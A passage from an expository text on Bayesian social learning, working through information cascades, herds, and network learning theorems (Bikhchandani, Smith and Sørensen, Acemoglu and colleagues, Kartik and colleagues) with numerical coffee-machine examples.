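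The agents that Molavi and colleagues study keep receiving new private signals while they talk. Their main assumption is *imperfect recall*: each agent treats her neighbours' current beliefs as a full summary of what they know and ignores everything they said before. Three further conditions then determine how she combines these beliefs. Renaming the states must make no difference, a neighbour's greater confidence in a state must increase her own, and the relative odds she gives to two states must depend only on her neighbours' relative odds for those two. If there are at least three possible states, only one kind of rule satisfies all four conditions. For any pair of states,

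new log-odds = log-likelihood ratio of the new signal + weighted sum of the previous log-odds

where the sum covers the agent herself and her neighbours. With only two states, the last condition has no force, but agents can still use the rule.

Whether the agents learn depends on the sum of their weights. If Nadia and Tom each give a weight of 1 to their own belief and to the other's, the sum is 2. The first exchange correctly pools their evidence, but each later one doubles their log-odds. Suppose they have seen one more good trial than bad between them, and receive no new evidence. They should both give H a probability of 0.7, but after five exchanges they would put the odds at about 772,000 to 1.

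All agents learn the state with probability one if the weights are constant and add up to 1, information can flow from every agent to every other, and the agents' signals together distinguish the states. Suppose Nadia and Tom each have a new trial every week and use weights of 1/2. Each trial then keeps a weight of 1/2 in both of their beliefs. Their log-odds grow half as fast as the evidence justifies, but still without limit and in the right direction. Molavi and colleagues prove that DeGroot's averaging of beliefs also leads to the truth under these conditions, because new signals keep arriving.

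Agents whose weights add up to more than 1 can become certain of the wrong state, because their earliest evidence keeps growing in importance. In the simplest case, one person has a trial every week and multiplies her previous log-odds by 1.1 before adding the new result. Her first trial always keeps at least 9 percent of the total weight, and she ends up certain of the wrong state about 3 percent of the time. If the weights add up to less than 1, agents forget old evidence too quickly and stay uncertain forever. With a factor of 0.9 instead of 1.1, her log-odds in state H would fluctuate around 3.39 (a belief of 0.967), however many trials she had.

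## Why can learning stop when only choices are seen?

People can become certain of the wrong state by counting the same evidence twice. Even if they count everything correctly, they can settle on the wrong option when they see only one another's choices, as happened in the restaurant queue. With binary signals, the log-odds move in equal steps from one person to the next, so it is easy to calculate how often a queue settles on the wrong option.

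### Where the log-odds stop

In what Bikhchandani and colleagues call the simple binary model in their 2021 survey, shoppers decide one after another whether to buy the coffee machine. Each starts with an even prior, has tried the machine once (p = 0.7), and sees every earlier choice but not the results of anyone else's trial. A shopper whose log-odds are exactly zero follows the result of her own trial.

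Nadia goes first. She buys if her trial went well and refuses if it went badly, so her choice reveals her signal and moves the social log-odds to 0.847 or −0.847. Suppose she buys. Tom buys too if his trial went well. If it went badly, the two signals cancel and he follows his own, so he refuses. His choice also reveals his signal. If both of them buy, Priya starts with social log-odds of 1.695. A bad trial would lower her log-odds only to 0.847, a belief of 0.7, so she buys however her trial went.

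| Social log-odds before a choice | After a good trial | After a bad trial | Does the choice reveal the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.847, buys | −0.847, refuses | Yes |
| +0.847 | +1.695, buys | 0, refuses | Yes |
| +1.695 | +2.542, buys | +0.847, buys | No |

The same holds in reverse when the social log-odds are negative. If Nadia and Tom make different choices, the social log-odds return to zero, and Priya and Omar face the same decisions Nadia and Tom did. Vives (2009), in *Learning from others and herding*, describes the model in terms of beliefs. With p = 0.7, shoppers use their own signals only while the social belief is between 0.3 and 0.7.

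When Priya's best choice no longer depends on her signal, she is in an *information cascade*. She buys with probability 1 in both states, so her purchase adds log(1/1) = 0 to the social log-odds, and Omar also starts from 1.695. His signal has the same distribution as hers, so he buys whatever the result of his trial, and by induction so does everyone after him. The social belief stays at 0.845 however many more people buy.

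Bikhchandani and colleagues extend this limit to other signals in what they call the Two-Signal Principle. Once the social log-odds exceed the weight of the strongest signal anyone can receive, the next person ignores her own signal. Until then, each choice can add at most that weight, so the social log-odds can never exceed twice that weight.

### How often the queue is wrong

A cascade is certain to start eventually. If the shoppers are taken in pairs, then in state H both members of a pair have good trials with probability p² = 0.49, and both have bad trials with probability (1 − p)² = 0.09. Either outcome starts a cascade. Their signals differ with probability 0.42, which leaves the next pair in the same position as the first. The probability that no cascade has started is 1.3 percent after ten shoppers and less than 0.02 percent after twenty.

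Mixed pairs leave the social log-odds at zero, so only the first matching pair matters. The probability that the cascade is correct is therefore

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) = 0.49/0.58 = 0.845

In the remaining 15.5 percent of queues, everyone eventually makes the wrong choice. Each pair has a 0.58 chance of matching, so a cascade starts after an average of 1/0.58 = 1.72 pairs. On average, only about 3.4 shoppers act on their own signals, however long the queue is.

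The next table compares this queue with one in which shoppers can also see every earlier trial.

| Position in the queue | Probability of a wrong choice, choices visible | Probability of a wrong choice, trials visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| 21 | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| 101 | 15.5% | 0.0013% |

When trials are visible, a shopper may still buy after a bad trial, but later shoppers see that trial and can decide not to buy if enough bad ones follow.

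Watching others helps even less when signals are weak. If each signal is right with probability 0.51, the cascade is right with probability only 0.52. A majority vote among 10,001 people, each with their own signal of that accuracy, would be right with probability 0.977.

### The same signals in a different order

Suppose the first four shoppers have two good trials and two bad ones. Anyone who saw all four trials would be back at even odds. But if the good trials come first, all four shoppers buy, and so does everyone after them. If the bad trials come first, nobody ever buys. In the other four orders, the first two shoppers have one good trial and one bad one, as do the next two, so the fifth shopper starts from even odds.

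The result also depends on what people do when they are indifferent. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues have them toss a coin. If Nadia has bought, Tom then buys with probability 0.85 in state H and 0.65 in state L, so his purchase adds only 0.268 to the social log-odds. The total of 1.116 is still enough to make Priya ignore a bad trial. The probability of a correct cascade falls to

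p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)) = 0.753

If indifferent people copy the person ahead instead, Tom always does what Nadia did, and the whole queue is right only when Nadia is right, which happens with probability 0.7.

Exact ties are unusual, but removing them also makes wrong cascades more common. Suppose the prior probability of H is 0.51. Nadia's purchase alone then starts a cascade, as in the restaurant queue, but a cascade of refusals still requires two refusals. The queue ends up right with probability 0.886 in state H and 0.620 in state L, or 0.756 overall. The figure of 0.845 therefore requires both an exactly even prior and a helpful rule for ties.

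A weak public report has the same effect as a tilted prior. If a magazine that is right 51 percent of the time reviews the machine before anyone chooses, the queue's eventual accuracy falls from 0.845 to 0.756. The review adds almost no information, but it makes Tom's choice less informative. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove in their 1992 paper that public information released before the first choice can leave some people worse off.

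They also show that a slightly less accurate first person can be better for everyone from the third person on. Suppose Nadia's signal is right with probability 0.71 and everyone else's with probability 0.7. Tom and everyone after him copy her choice, so they are all right with probability 0.71. If her accuracy is 0.69 instead, Tom follows his own signal when they disagree, and the choice the queue eventually settles on is right with probability 0.80. According to the 2021 survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, and some courts still use a similar order.

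### Breaking a cascade or delaying it

Choices made during a cascade reveal no new information, so the cascade never becomes harder to break. Suppose a thousand people have bought the machine and a laboratory then publishes a test that is as informative as one bad trial. The social log-odds fall from 1.695 to 0.847. If the next shopper has a bad trial, she is indifferent, follows her own signal and refuses. The test makes shoppers use their own signals again, but it does not reverse the cascade by itself, since a shopper with a good trial would buy and restart it.

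The 1992 paper makes a stronger claim, that a public signal weaker than any one person's private signal can break a cascade. This depends on indifferent people tossing a coin. The second purchase in a row then adds only 0.268 to the log-likelihood ratio, so a public signal that is right just over 57 percent of the time is enough to cancel it. If indifferent people follow their own signals instead, the public signal has to be at least as accurate as a private one.

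A better-informed person can also break a cascade if she arrives late. In the simple binary model, she will refuse after a bad signal if that signal is right with probability above 0.845. Repeated public information eventually leads the whole queue to the correct choice. In a numerical example in the 1992 paper, with p = 0.75 and coin tosses at ties, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81 without public signals. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this probability to 0.86, and ten per thousand raise it to 0.98.

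Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a cascade may have formed and then reversed in a New Mexico village. The share of its 84 growers who planted a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947. It fell to 3 percent two years later, after the villagers decided the corn tasted worse. However, the villagers' own experience of eating the corn could explain the reversal without a cascade.

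Another remedy is to stop the first few people from seeing one another's choices. Banerjee shows that this can make a large population better off on average, even though those first few people have less information. In the simple binary model, suppose the first eleven shoppers choose privately and everyone after them sees all earlier choices. Each of the eleven choices then reveals that shopper's signal, and the probability that the queue ends up wrong falls from 15.5 to 5.1 percent. The first eleven together make about 1.1 fewer correct choices on average, but later shoppers are right more often, which makes up for the loss after about a dozen more people.

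### Herds without cascades

Economists say that a *herd* has formed when everyone from some point on makes the same choice. Whether people are in a herd depends only on what they do, while whether they are in a cascade depends on what they would have done with different signals. In the simple binary model, a cascade always leads to a herd. With other signals, a herd can form although nobody is ever in a cascade. (The terms vary. Lee's *On the convergence of informational cascades* (1993) uses "cascade" for any sequence of choices that converges.)

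Smith and Sørensen's encyclopedia entry *Observational Learning* gives an example in which private beliefs lie between 1/3 and 2/3, with all values in this range equally likely before anyone knows the state. The table applies their formulas to the coffee machine, with an even prior.

| Purchases in a row so far | Social belief in H | Next shopper refuses, state H | Next shopper refuses, state L | Social belief after a refusal |
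|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 41.7% | 58.3% | 0.417 |
| 1 | 0.583 | 18.8% | 31.3% | 0.457 |
| 3 | 0.643 | 4.8% | 9.1% | 0.487 |
| 5 | 0.660 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 0.496 |

If everyone keeps buying, the social belief approaches 2/3 but never reaches it. At 2/3, even the lowest private belief, 1/3, would only just cancel it, so before that point there is always some chance that the next shopper refuses. A single refusal outweighs all the purchases before it, because only someone with strong evidence for L would refuse after them. But the chance of a refusal shrinks so fast that, with probability one, either the refusals or the purchases eventually stop. This is a *limit cascade*: the social belief converges to a value short of certainty, and everyone ends up making the same choice, which may be wrong.

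The probability of a wrong herd follows from the average factor that Turing noticed. Each observed choice multiplies the odds against the true state by a factor whose average is 1, so the expected odds stay at their starting value of 1. In the long run the odds against the truth approach 1/2 if the herd is right and 2 if it is wrong. For their average to be 1, the herd must be right with probability 2/3. A shopper choosing alone is right with probability 0.583, so an endless queue raises that probability by only about eight percentage points. The same method gives 0.845 in the simple binary model, where the odds against the truth end at 9/49 or 49/9.

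Smith and Sørensen argue that true cascades are the exception. They prove that nobody enters a cascade after the first choice if the distribution of log-likelihood ratios is log-concave, as most common continuous distributions are. Most early papers used signals with finitely many values, which violate this condition. Bikhchandani and colleagues answer in the survey that the practical implication is essentially the same, since a society can settle on the wrong choice forever with or without a true cascade.

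People should react differently to a dissenter in a limit cascade than in a true cascade. In a limit cascade, a single refusal can bring the social belief back to about one half, whereas in a true cascade a rational person never refuses. Smith and Sørensen doubt that one person could overturn the choices of a million others. If a fixed share of people choose at random, a refusal may be random too, so it changes the social belief much less, though beliefs still converge to the same limits.

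All these wrong herds require a limit on how strong private evidence can be.

### When people have more than two options

Choices reveal much more when people can pick any number between 0 and 1, as in the earlier squared-distance example. In *On the role of responsiveness in rational herds*, Ali (2018) calls a decision problem *responsive* if any two different beliefs lead to different best choices. In a responsive problem like this one, each choice reveals the chooser's belief and therefore her signal. People learn the state with probability one, even from weak signals, because seeing the choices is equivalent to seeing the signals.

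People's choices can stop responding to their signals even when they have a continuous range of options. In a variant from the 2021 survey, nobody can choose a number above 3/4, so everyone whose belief is above 3/4 chooses 3/4. With p = 0.7, a cascade starts once good signals outnumber bad ones by three. The next person's belief will then be at least 0.845, even after a bad signal, so she chooses 3/4 whichever signal she gets.

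If the state is H, the queue always reaches this point. Everyone then makes the best available choice, but the social belief stays at 0.927. If the state is L, good signals get three ahead at some point with probability (3/7)³ = 0.079, and everyone from then on chooses 3/4, although the best choice is 0. Otherwise the social belief in H goes to zero, because people's choices keep revealing their signals however low the belief falls.

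Ali proves that learning fails with positive probability when private evidence has limited strength and any choice that is best under certainty is also best near certainty. The condition on choices always holds when there are finitely many options. More options usually delay a cascade and make it more accurate, but the survey notes that an additional option can do harm. For example, people may settle on an attractive compromise before they have revealed much about their signals.

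Vives concludes that wrong herds are not a robust phenomenon, since they disappear when people can adjust their choices finely and their rewards depend on how close they come to the best choice. Ali also cites a theorem by Arieli and Mueller-Frank that supports this view. If the set of options has no isolated points, all continuous payoff functions except a mathematically negligible set make the problem responsive. But the exceptions include some simple, realistic problems. For example, people cannot rent a scooter for less than zero time, so the mildly pessimistic and the very pessimistic both choose not to rent.

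In Banerjee's main model, learning fails for a different reason. People choose any point on a line, and only one point pays a reward, with nothing for a near miss. Each person has a signal with probability α. The signal is the right point with probability β and a random point otherwise. If two people get the same signal, it must be right, since two random points almost never coincide. But someone without a signal copies an earlier choice if anyone ahead of her seems to have had a signal. The next person sees two people at the same point and cannot tell whether the second had evidence of her own. So she chooses that point too, unless her own signal matches a point that somebody has already chosen.

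After this first act of copying, nobody tries a new point. The right one stays undiscovered if the first signal is wrong and every further signal before the copying starts is wrong too. The probability of this is

(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β))

If α and β are both 1/2, the formula gives 1/3, so in one population out of three nobody ever finds the right point, however many people there are. If people had all chosen without watching one another, about a quarter of them would have found it.

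Banerjee's all-or-nothing reward gives people no reason to compromise between two candidate points. He conjectured that with continuous payoffs, choices would typically reveal what people know. Huck and Oechssler (1997), in *Informational Cascades with Continuous Action Spaces*, give a counterexample in which people choose points on a circle and lose the squared distance to an unknown target. The circle is divided into two arcs, and each person receives a signal about which arc contains the target. Only the midpoints of the arcs can be best, so in effect people choose between two options, and a cascade always starts.

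Suppose the longer arc makes up 51 percent of the circle, and one signal for either arc makes a person 57 percent sure that the target is there. When the target is in the longer arc, the queue settles on the wrong midpoint 47 percent of the time. With three arcs and three possible signals, Huck and Oechssler find that cascades do not occur, because people choose points away from the midpoints, which reveals their signals.

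## Which networks let agents who see only choices reach the truth?

When people choose in turn and everyone sees all earlier choices, they can settle on the worse option forever. Most people see only a few of the earlier choices, which could help or hurt. Acemoglu and colleagues prove four theorems about when *asymptotic learning* occurs, meaning that the probability that the n-th agent chooses correctly goes to one as n grows. Whether it occurs depends on how strong private evidence can be and on whose choices the late agents see.

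### How strong private evidence can be

Private beliefs are *bounded* if there is a limit to how strong any one agent's evidence can be. They are *unbounded* if evidence of any strength, in either direction, is possible. A symmetric signal with accuracy p gives a private belief of either p or 1 − p, so if each shopper tries the coffee machine once and p = 0.7, private beliefs are always 0.7 or 0.3. More trials raise the limit but don't remove it. If each shopper tries the machine ten times, one shopper's evidence can multiply the odds by at most (7/3)^10, or about 4,800.

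Beliefs become unbounded if the number of trials per shopper has no upper limit. Suppose half of all shoppers try the machine once, a quarter try it twice, an eighth three times, and so on. A shopper whose k trials all go well has a log-likelihood ratio of 0.847k. Every value of k has a positive probability, so a shopper's evidence can exceed any given level.

Beliefs can be unbounded even when shoppers have little evidence, since these shoppers make only two trials each on average. If every shopper instead made exactly 101 trials, beliefs would be bounded, but a shopper choosing alone would be wrong only about 13 times in a million. So even when learning provably fails, the chance of error may be very small.

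According to Acemoglu and colleagues, Smith and Sørensen proved in 2000 that when everybody sees all earlier choices, asymptotic learning occurs if and only if private beliefs are unbounded. The four theorems extend this work to other networks.

### Whom the late agents see

A network has *expanding observations* if, for any fixed group of early agents, the chance that a late agent sees nobody outside that group goes to zero. The condition holds if each agent sees everyone before her, only her immediate predecessor, or one earlier agent picked at random. It also holds if even-numbered agents see only even-numbered ones and odd-numbered agents see only odd-numbered ones, although the two groups then never learn from each other. It fails if everybody sees only the first ten agents.

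The first theorem is that asymptotic learning never occurs without expanding observations, however strong private signals can be. An agent who sees only choices made by the first ten agents can do no better than if she knew their signals as well as her own. With one p = 0.7 signal each, she would then be right with probability 0.92. If every late agent has a 10 percent chance of being in this position, none of them can be right with probability above 0.992.

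The main positive result is the second theorem, that asymptotic learning occurs in every equilibrium if private beliefs are unbounded and observations expand. This holds even if some agents are far more visible than others, as when everybody sees agent 1 and one random predecessor. Agents know whom they are watching, so they can allow for agent 1's influence on everybody else. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast this with a 1998 model by Smith and Sørensen in which agents see a sample of choices without knowing who made them, and learning fails if some agents appear too often in the samples.

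### Copying the best neighbour, with exceptions

An obvious way to prove the second theorem would be to show that social beliefs move steadily towards the truth as agents see more choices. This does not work on general networks, because a choice of H can be evidence for L. In the earlier example with eight agents, agent 8's social belief in H falls from 0.961 to 0.039 when agent 1 switches from L to H and nobody else's choice changes. (The working paper misprints two factors in its calculation of the second figure. Lobel (2009), in *Social Networks*, the thesis of one of its authors, gives them correctly.)

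Acemoglu and colleagues therefore track how often agents are right instead of what they believe. Their argument, the *improvement principle*, starts from the fact that an agent can always copy the neighbour who is most often right. A Bayesian agent makes the best use of everything she sees, so she must be right at least as often as that neighbour. This alone would allow accuracy to stay level forever. But if private beliefs are unbounded, the agent sometimes has evidence strong enough to overrule her neighbour, which makes her right more often than the neighbour is.

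Lobel calculates the gain for the signals in the eight-agent example. Before anyone knows the state, a private belief is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent sees one neighbour, who is right with probability z in either state. She should copy the neighbour unless her private belief in the other option is above z. In state H, two kinds of overruling can occur:

- The neighbour is wrong with probability 1 − z, and the agent then corrects the mistake with probability 1 − z².
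- The neighbour is right with probability z, and the agent then wrongly overrules her with probability (1 − z)².

The agent is therefore right with probability

z + (1 − z)(1 − z²) − z(1 − z)² = z + (1 − z)²

An agent choosing alone is right with probability 0.75. If each agent sees only her immediate predecessor, the next three are right with probability 0.813, 0.848 and 0.871. The gains shrink, but accuracy can level off only at 1.

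For general signals, the proof uses the fact that if the neighbour is right with probability α, the gain is at least (1 − α)²/8 times the smaller of the probabilities of two events. The first is that a private belief in H is below (1 − α)/2 when the state is H, and the second is that it is above (1 + α)/2 when the state is L. With unbounded beliefs, both probabilities are positive whenever α is below 1.

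The same thing happens with binary signals if there is no limit on how many a shopper can have. Suppose half the shoppers have one trial, a quarter have two, and so on, and one of them sees a neighbour who is right with probability 0.9. The neighbour's choice carries a log-likelihood ratio of 2.197. To overrule it, the shopper needs at least three more trials favouring the other option than favouring the neighbour's, since 3 × 0.847 = 2.542. Few shoppers have such evidence, so a shopper who watches this neighbour is right with probability 0.904, only slightly more than the neighbour.

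Expanding observations let these small gains accumulate. Suppose everybody from agent 1,000 onwards is right with probability at least 0.9. A sufficiently late agent almost certainly sees somebody beyond agent 1,000 and can improve on 0.9, so from some later point everybody is right with probability above, say, 0.902. Repeating the argument keeps raising this minimum. It must converge to 1, because an agent can always improve on a neighbour who is right with probability below 1. Seeing several neighbours does no harm, because the agent could ignore all but the best one.

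### How little agents can see

Since almost any new observation is enough, learning with unbounded beliefs can survive on very sparse networks. Acemoglu and colleagues study a family of networks in which agent n sees each earlier agent with probability

A/(n − 1)^C

independently of the others, where A and C are positive constants. On average she sees A(n − 1)^(1−C) people. If C is below 1, this number grows without limit and asymptotic learning occurs. If C is 1 or more, learning fails, because the chance that an agent sees nobody at all does not go to zero. The table shows this chance for A = 1.

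| C | Agent 101 | Agent 10,001 | Agent 1,000,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 8.1% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 1.1 | 53% | 67% | 78% |

When C = 1 and A = 1, each agent sees one person on average, but 37 percent see nobody. If someone choosing alone is right with probability 0.75, late agents are right with probability at most 0.908. Raising A makes isolation rarer but doesn't eliminate it, because the chance of seeing nobody approaches e^(−A).

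The average number of people an agent sees does not by itself determine whether learning succeeds. With unbounded beliefs, learning succeeds even if each agent sees only her immediate predecessor. Acemoglu and colleagues show that in a network without randomness, learning occurs with unbounded beliefs if and only if the length of the longest chain of observations ending at agent n goes to infinity as n does. Suppose that agent n sees only agent n/2, rounded down. Agent 1,000 then sees agent 500, who saw agent 250, and so on back to agent 1, a chain of ten people. For agent 1,000,000 the chain has only 20 people, but its length keeps growing with n, so learning occurs.

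### One binary signal each

The third theorem covers bounded beliefs, and so it applies when each shopper has one trial. Asymptotic learning then fails in each of these cases:

- Everybody sees all earlier choices.
- Everybody sees at most one earlier choice.
- Nobody sees more than some fixed number of choices, and the latest person an agent sees is, with probability one, further and further down the queue.

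When every agent sees all earlier choices, the proof shows that the social belief always stays within a fixed range. For p = 0.7, it stays between 0.155 and 0.845, the two beliefs at which learning stops in the simple queue.

When agents see at most one choice, they soon gain nothing from seeing it. Suppose that each shopper sees only the choice of the person immediately ahead. Nadia is right with probability 0.7. Tom sees her choice and has a signal of the same quality, so he is indifferent if his signal disagrees with her choice, and he is also right with probability 0.7. If indifferent shoppers follow their own signals, everyone after him is right with the same probability.

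Treating ties unevenly can help a little. If Tom always buys when he is undecided, his refusals become more informative and his purchases less so. Priya, who sees only Tom, is then right with probability 0.742. But there is a ceiling. The paper's online appendix, *Omitted Proofs from "Bayesian Learning in Social Networks"*, gives a formula that for symmetric binary signals reduces to

highest possible accuracy = 3/2 − 1/(2p)

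With p = 0.7 this is 0.786, whichever single person each agent sees.

With bounded beliefs, agents who each see several recent choices fail to learn the truth. The proof is by contradiction. If learning occurred, late agents would almost always be right, so a late agent whose neighbours all chose H would be nearly certain of H, and no private signal could change her mind. But in state L there is a positive probability that the early agents all choose H by mistake. Everyone after them would then choose H too, so late agents would not almost always be right. The same result holds if each agent sees a fixed number of predecessors picked at random.

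### When a few agents see nobody

The fourth theorem, however, shows that asymptotic learning can occur even with bounded beliefs. Suppose that agent n sees nobody with probability 1/n and otherwise sees all earlier choices. Asymptotic learning then occurs even if each agent has only one binary signal. More generally, the probability of seeing nobody must go to zero as n grows, but slowly enough that the probabilities for all agents add up to infinity.

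To see how this works, take p = 0.7 and suppose that the social log-odds are above 0.847. Anyone who sees the earlier choices buys, whatever her own trial showed. An isolated shopper follows her own trial. Agent n therefore refuses only if she is isolated and had a bad trial, which has probability 0.3/n in state H and 0.7/n in state L. A refusal changes the social log-odds by

log(0.3/0.7) = −0.847

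so it counts as one full bad signal, although nobody else knows that she was isolated. A purchase reveals much less, because it probably came from someone who was following the others. It adds

log((1 − 0.3/n)/(1 − 0.7/n))

which is about 0.4/n, or 0.042 for agent 10 and 0.004 for agent 100.

On average, agent n's choice moves the log-odds up by about 0.146/n in state H and down by about 0.193/n in state L. These steps add up to infinity because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If shoppers have wrongly started to buy, isolated refusals eventually bring the log-odds back to the range where everyone uses her own signal.

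The proof that the queue ends up at the truth uses an onlooker who sees every choice. Her belief must converge, because a Bayesian's belief cannot swing back and forth forever. But isolated shoppers with bad trials keep arriving, and each one who refuses during a run of purchases lowers her log-odds by 0.847. That would noticeably change any belief short of certainty, so her belief can converge only to 0 or 1. It cannot converge to certainty of the false state, because the expected odds against the truth never rise above their starting value. Late agents usually see what the onlooker sees, so they are almost always right.

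The occasional isolated agents can still see some choices, as long as what they see could never outweigh the strongest private signal. Acemoglu and colleagues call such a neighbourhood *nonpersuasive*. If every shopper has three trials, seeing only Nadia's purchase is nonpersuasive, because it adds 1.289 to the log-odds and three bad trials subtract 2.542. If every shopper has one symmetric trial, even a single observed choice can balance the observer's own signal, so the isolated agents must see no choices at all.

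Lobel corrects the paper's definition for asymmetric signals. If private beliefs lie between 0.2 and 0.6, the social belief must be strictly between 0.4 and 0.8. The working paper instead gives 0.2 and 0.6 as the limits. At a social belief of 0.3, for example, even the highest private belief brings the sum of the two to only 0.9, too low for the agent to choose H.

The theorem depends on isolation being random, so that no position carries a lasting disadvantage. Suppose instead that the agents in prime-numbered positions see nobody, and everybody knows this. The others can treat each isolated choice as a separate signal, and they learn the truth. But agents in prime positions are still wrong with probability 0.3, however late they choose, so the probability that the n-th agent is right does not converge to one. Whether this counts as a failure depends partly on how learning is defined, since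 prime numbers become rare and the share of agents who are wrong goes to zero.

| Whom agent n sees | Unbounded private beliefs | One signal each, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone before her | Learning | No learning |
| Only her immediate predecessor | Learning | No learning |
| A fixed number of random predecessors | Learning | No learning |
| Only some of the first ten agents | No learning | No learning |
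| Nobody with probability 1/n, otherwise everyone | Learning | Learning |

Mistakes never stop even in the last network, though they become ever rarer. About 14 of the first million agents are isolated, and about four of those are wrong. Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis, in *On Learning with Finite Memory*, prove that with bounded signals, no rule for making choices can guarantee that everyone from some point on is right, whichever predecessors the agents see. Any endless run of correct choices that is possible in state H is also possible in state L, because no signal rules either state out or comes close enough to doing so.

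### Rules that selfish agents would not follow

So far each agent has cared only about her own choice. Drakopoulos and colleagues also ask what a designer could achieve by telling agents how to choose, when each agent has a bounded signal and sees only the last K choices. No set of rules leads to asymptotic learning if K = 1, but some do if K is 2 or more.

Their rules for K = 2 use the last two choices to store a verdict, either HH or LL, and divide the queue into blocks that test it. Suppose the verdict is LL at the start of a block that tests for H. If the first agent in the block has a good signal, she occasionally chooses H to start a search. The next agent chooses L whatever her signal, which keeps the search going. The one after that chooses H if her signal is good, and the pattern H, L, H, L continues as long as every second agent has a good signal. If one of those agents has a bad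 signal, she chooses L, which ends the search and restores LL. If the search lasts to the end of the block, the verdict becomes HH. Other blocks test for L in the same way.

The blocks have to lengthen at the right rate. In the m-th pair of blocks, a search starts with probability 1/m if the first agent's signal allows it. With p = 0.7, changing the verdict to H takes a run of good signals whose length is the base-2 logarithm of log m, rounded up. In the millionth pair, the run is four signals long and has probability 0.240 in state H and 0.008 in state L. Over all blocks, the probabilities of changing LL to HH add up to infinity in state H and to a finite number in state L. A wrong verdict of LL is therefore certain to be overturned eventually, while a correct one is overturned only finitely often.

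These rules sometimes require agents to choose an option they believe is worse, so selfish agents would not follow them. Drakopoulos and colleagues prove that learning fails even if agents value correct choices by everyone after them, but discount choices further in the future. This holds in every equilibrium, for every K and every discount factor below 1. If learning did occur, K identical choices in a row would become almost conclusive evidence. A late agent would then lose more by choosing differently than her successors could gain from it, so she would copy, and a run of wrong choices could last forever.

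### Linked neighbourhoods and different tastes

The improvement principle relies on neighbourhoods being drawn independently of one another. Otherwise, the fact that an agent sees someone can be a sign that this person was badly informed.

Suppose that agent n sees nobody with probability 1/n, and otherwise sees only the most recent agent who saw nobody. That agent is equally likely to be any of the n − 1 earlier agents, so observations expand. If whom each agent sees were drawn independently, unbounded beliefs would guarantee learning. Here the draws are dependent, and agent n can only see someone who relied on their own signal alone, so her choice reflects at most two people's signals. With the signals in Lobel's example, late agents are right with probability only about 0.813.

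In 2015, Lobel and Sadler dropped the assumption that neighbourhoods are independent. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (Kartik, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that Lobel and Sadler used the improvement principle to prove *information diffusion*, a weaker property that can hold even when learning fails. The paper also proves a related guarantee for independent neighbourhoods. If observations expand, late agents do at least as well as they would under the worst combination of social beliefs at which no private signal would change anyone's choice. When private beliefs lie between 1/3 and 2/3, those social beliefs are at most 1/3 or at least 2/3, so late agents are right with probability of at least about 2/3, even if each sees only one random predecessor.

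Agents may also want different things. A shopper may buy the coffee machine because she thinks it is good or because it suits her kitchen. Lobel proves that this makes her choice less useful to others when each agent sees only one neighbour, since copying somebody with different tastes is no longer safe. But when everyone sees all earlier choices, diverse tastes can help. If tastes vary enough, there are always some people whose private signals decide their choices, so choices keep revealing information and learning can occur even with bounded beliefs.

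### More than two states

With two states, evidence of unlimited strength in both directions is enough to identify either one. With three, it may not be. Suppose that a machine's coffee is too weak, right or too strong, and code these states as 1, 2 and 3. Each shopper's signal is the true value plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A very low signal can make her almost certain of state 1, and a very high one almost certain of state 3. But no signal can make her certain of state 2. Starting from equal probabilities, even a signal of exactly 2 raises her belief in state 2 to only

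1/(1 + 2e^(−0.5)) = 0.45

If the customer should buy only when she thinks the probability that the coffee is right exceeds one half, she never buys, and neither does anyone after her in the queue. In a third of all cases, the machine is good and nobody buys from it.

Learning does occur with the same signals if stronger coffee is always better and the machine is worth buying in states 2 and 3. A signal can then be high enough to persuade anyone to buy, or low enough to persuade anyone not to. Kartik and colleagues conclude that with more than two states, learning depends on preferences and information together. Their joint condition, *excludability*, requires that for any two options, an agent can receive a signal that makes her almost certain that one is better than the other, whatever her earlier belief, unless that belief had ruled this out.

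If excludability holds, agents learn to make the right choice on every network with expanding observations. If excludability doesn't hold and there are finitely many states, learning fails for at least one set of options. With two states, excludability is equivalent to unbounded beliefs.

Excludability requires only that an agent be able to reject a wrong option, not that any one signal lead her to the best one. A simulated example by Kartik and colleagues has three options, each best in one of three states, and everybody sees all earlier choices. State 2 is true but has a prior probability of only 0.1, and at first no signal could persuade anyone to choose option 2. The early agents switch between options 1 and 3, because some have strong evidence against whichever option their predecessor chose. These switches gradually make state 2 more probable, until some agents choose option 2 and later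 agents settle on it.

For states that can be ordered, such as levels of quality, excludability follows from two simpler conditions. First, as the state rises, an agent's preference between any two options can reverse at most once. Second, for every state, some signals must make her almost certain that the truth is at least that high, and others that it is at most that high. Normally distributed signals meet the second condition. The preference for coffee that is neither too weak nor too strong violates the first, since buying is worse in state 1, better in state 2 and worse again in state 3.

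Binary signals can do more than a single normally distributed signal if there is no upper limit on their number. Suppose that a trial goes well with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 in the three states. If a shopper has 50 good trials out of 100, that result is about 6,100 times as probable in the middle state as in either of the others. With enough trials she can become almost certain of any state, so beliefs are unbounded and learning occurs whatever people's preferences are.

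## How quickly do agents reach the truth?

Asymptotic learning means only that sufficiently late agents are almost always right. Depending on the network, reaching that accuracy may take a few hundred agents or more than a million.

### When everyone sees the signals

Learning is fastest when each agent sees all earlier signals. Suppose the state is H, and let S be the sum of the log-likelihood ratios of n binary signals. With an even prior, the agent can be wrong only if S is zero or less. In that case e^(−S/2) is at least 1, so the probability of an error cannot exceed the average value of e^(−S/2). Because the signals are independent given the state, this average is a product of n equal factors:

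p × √((1 − p)/p) + (1 − p) × √(p/(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

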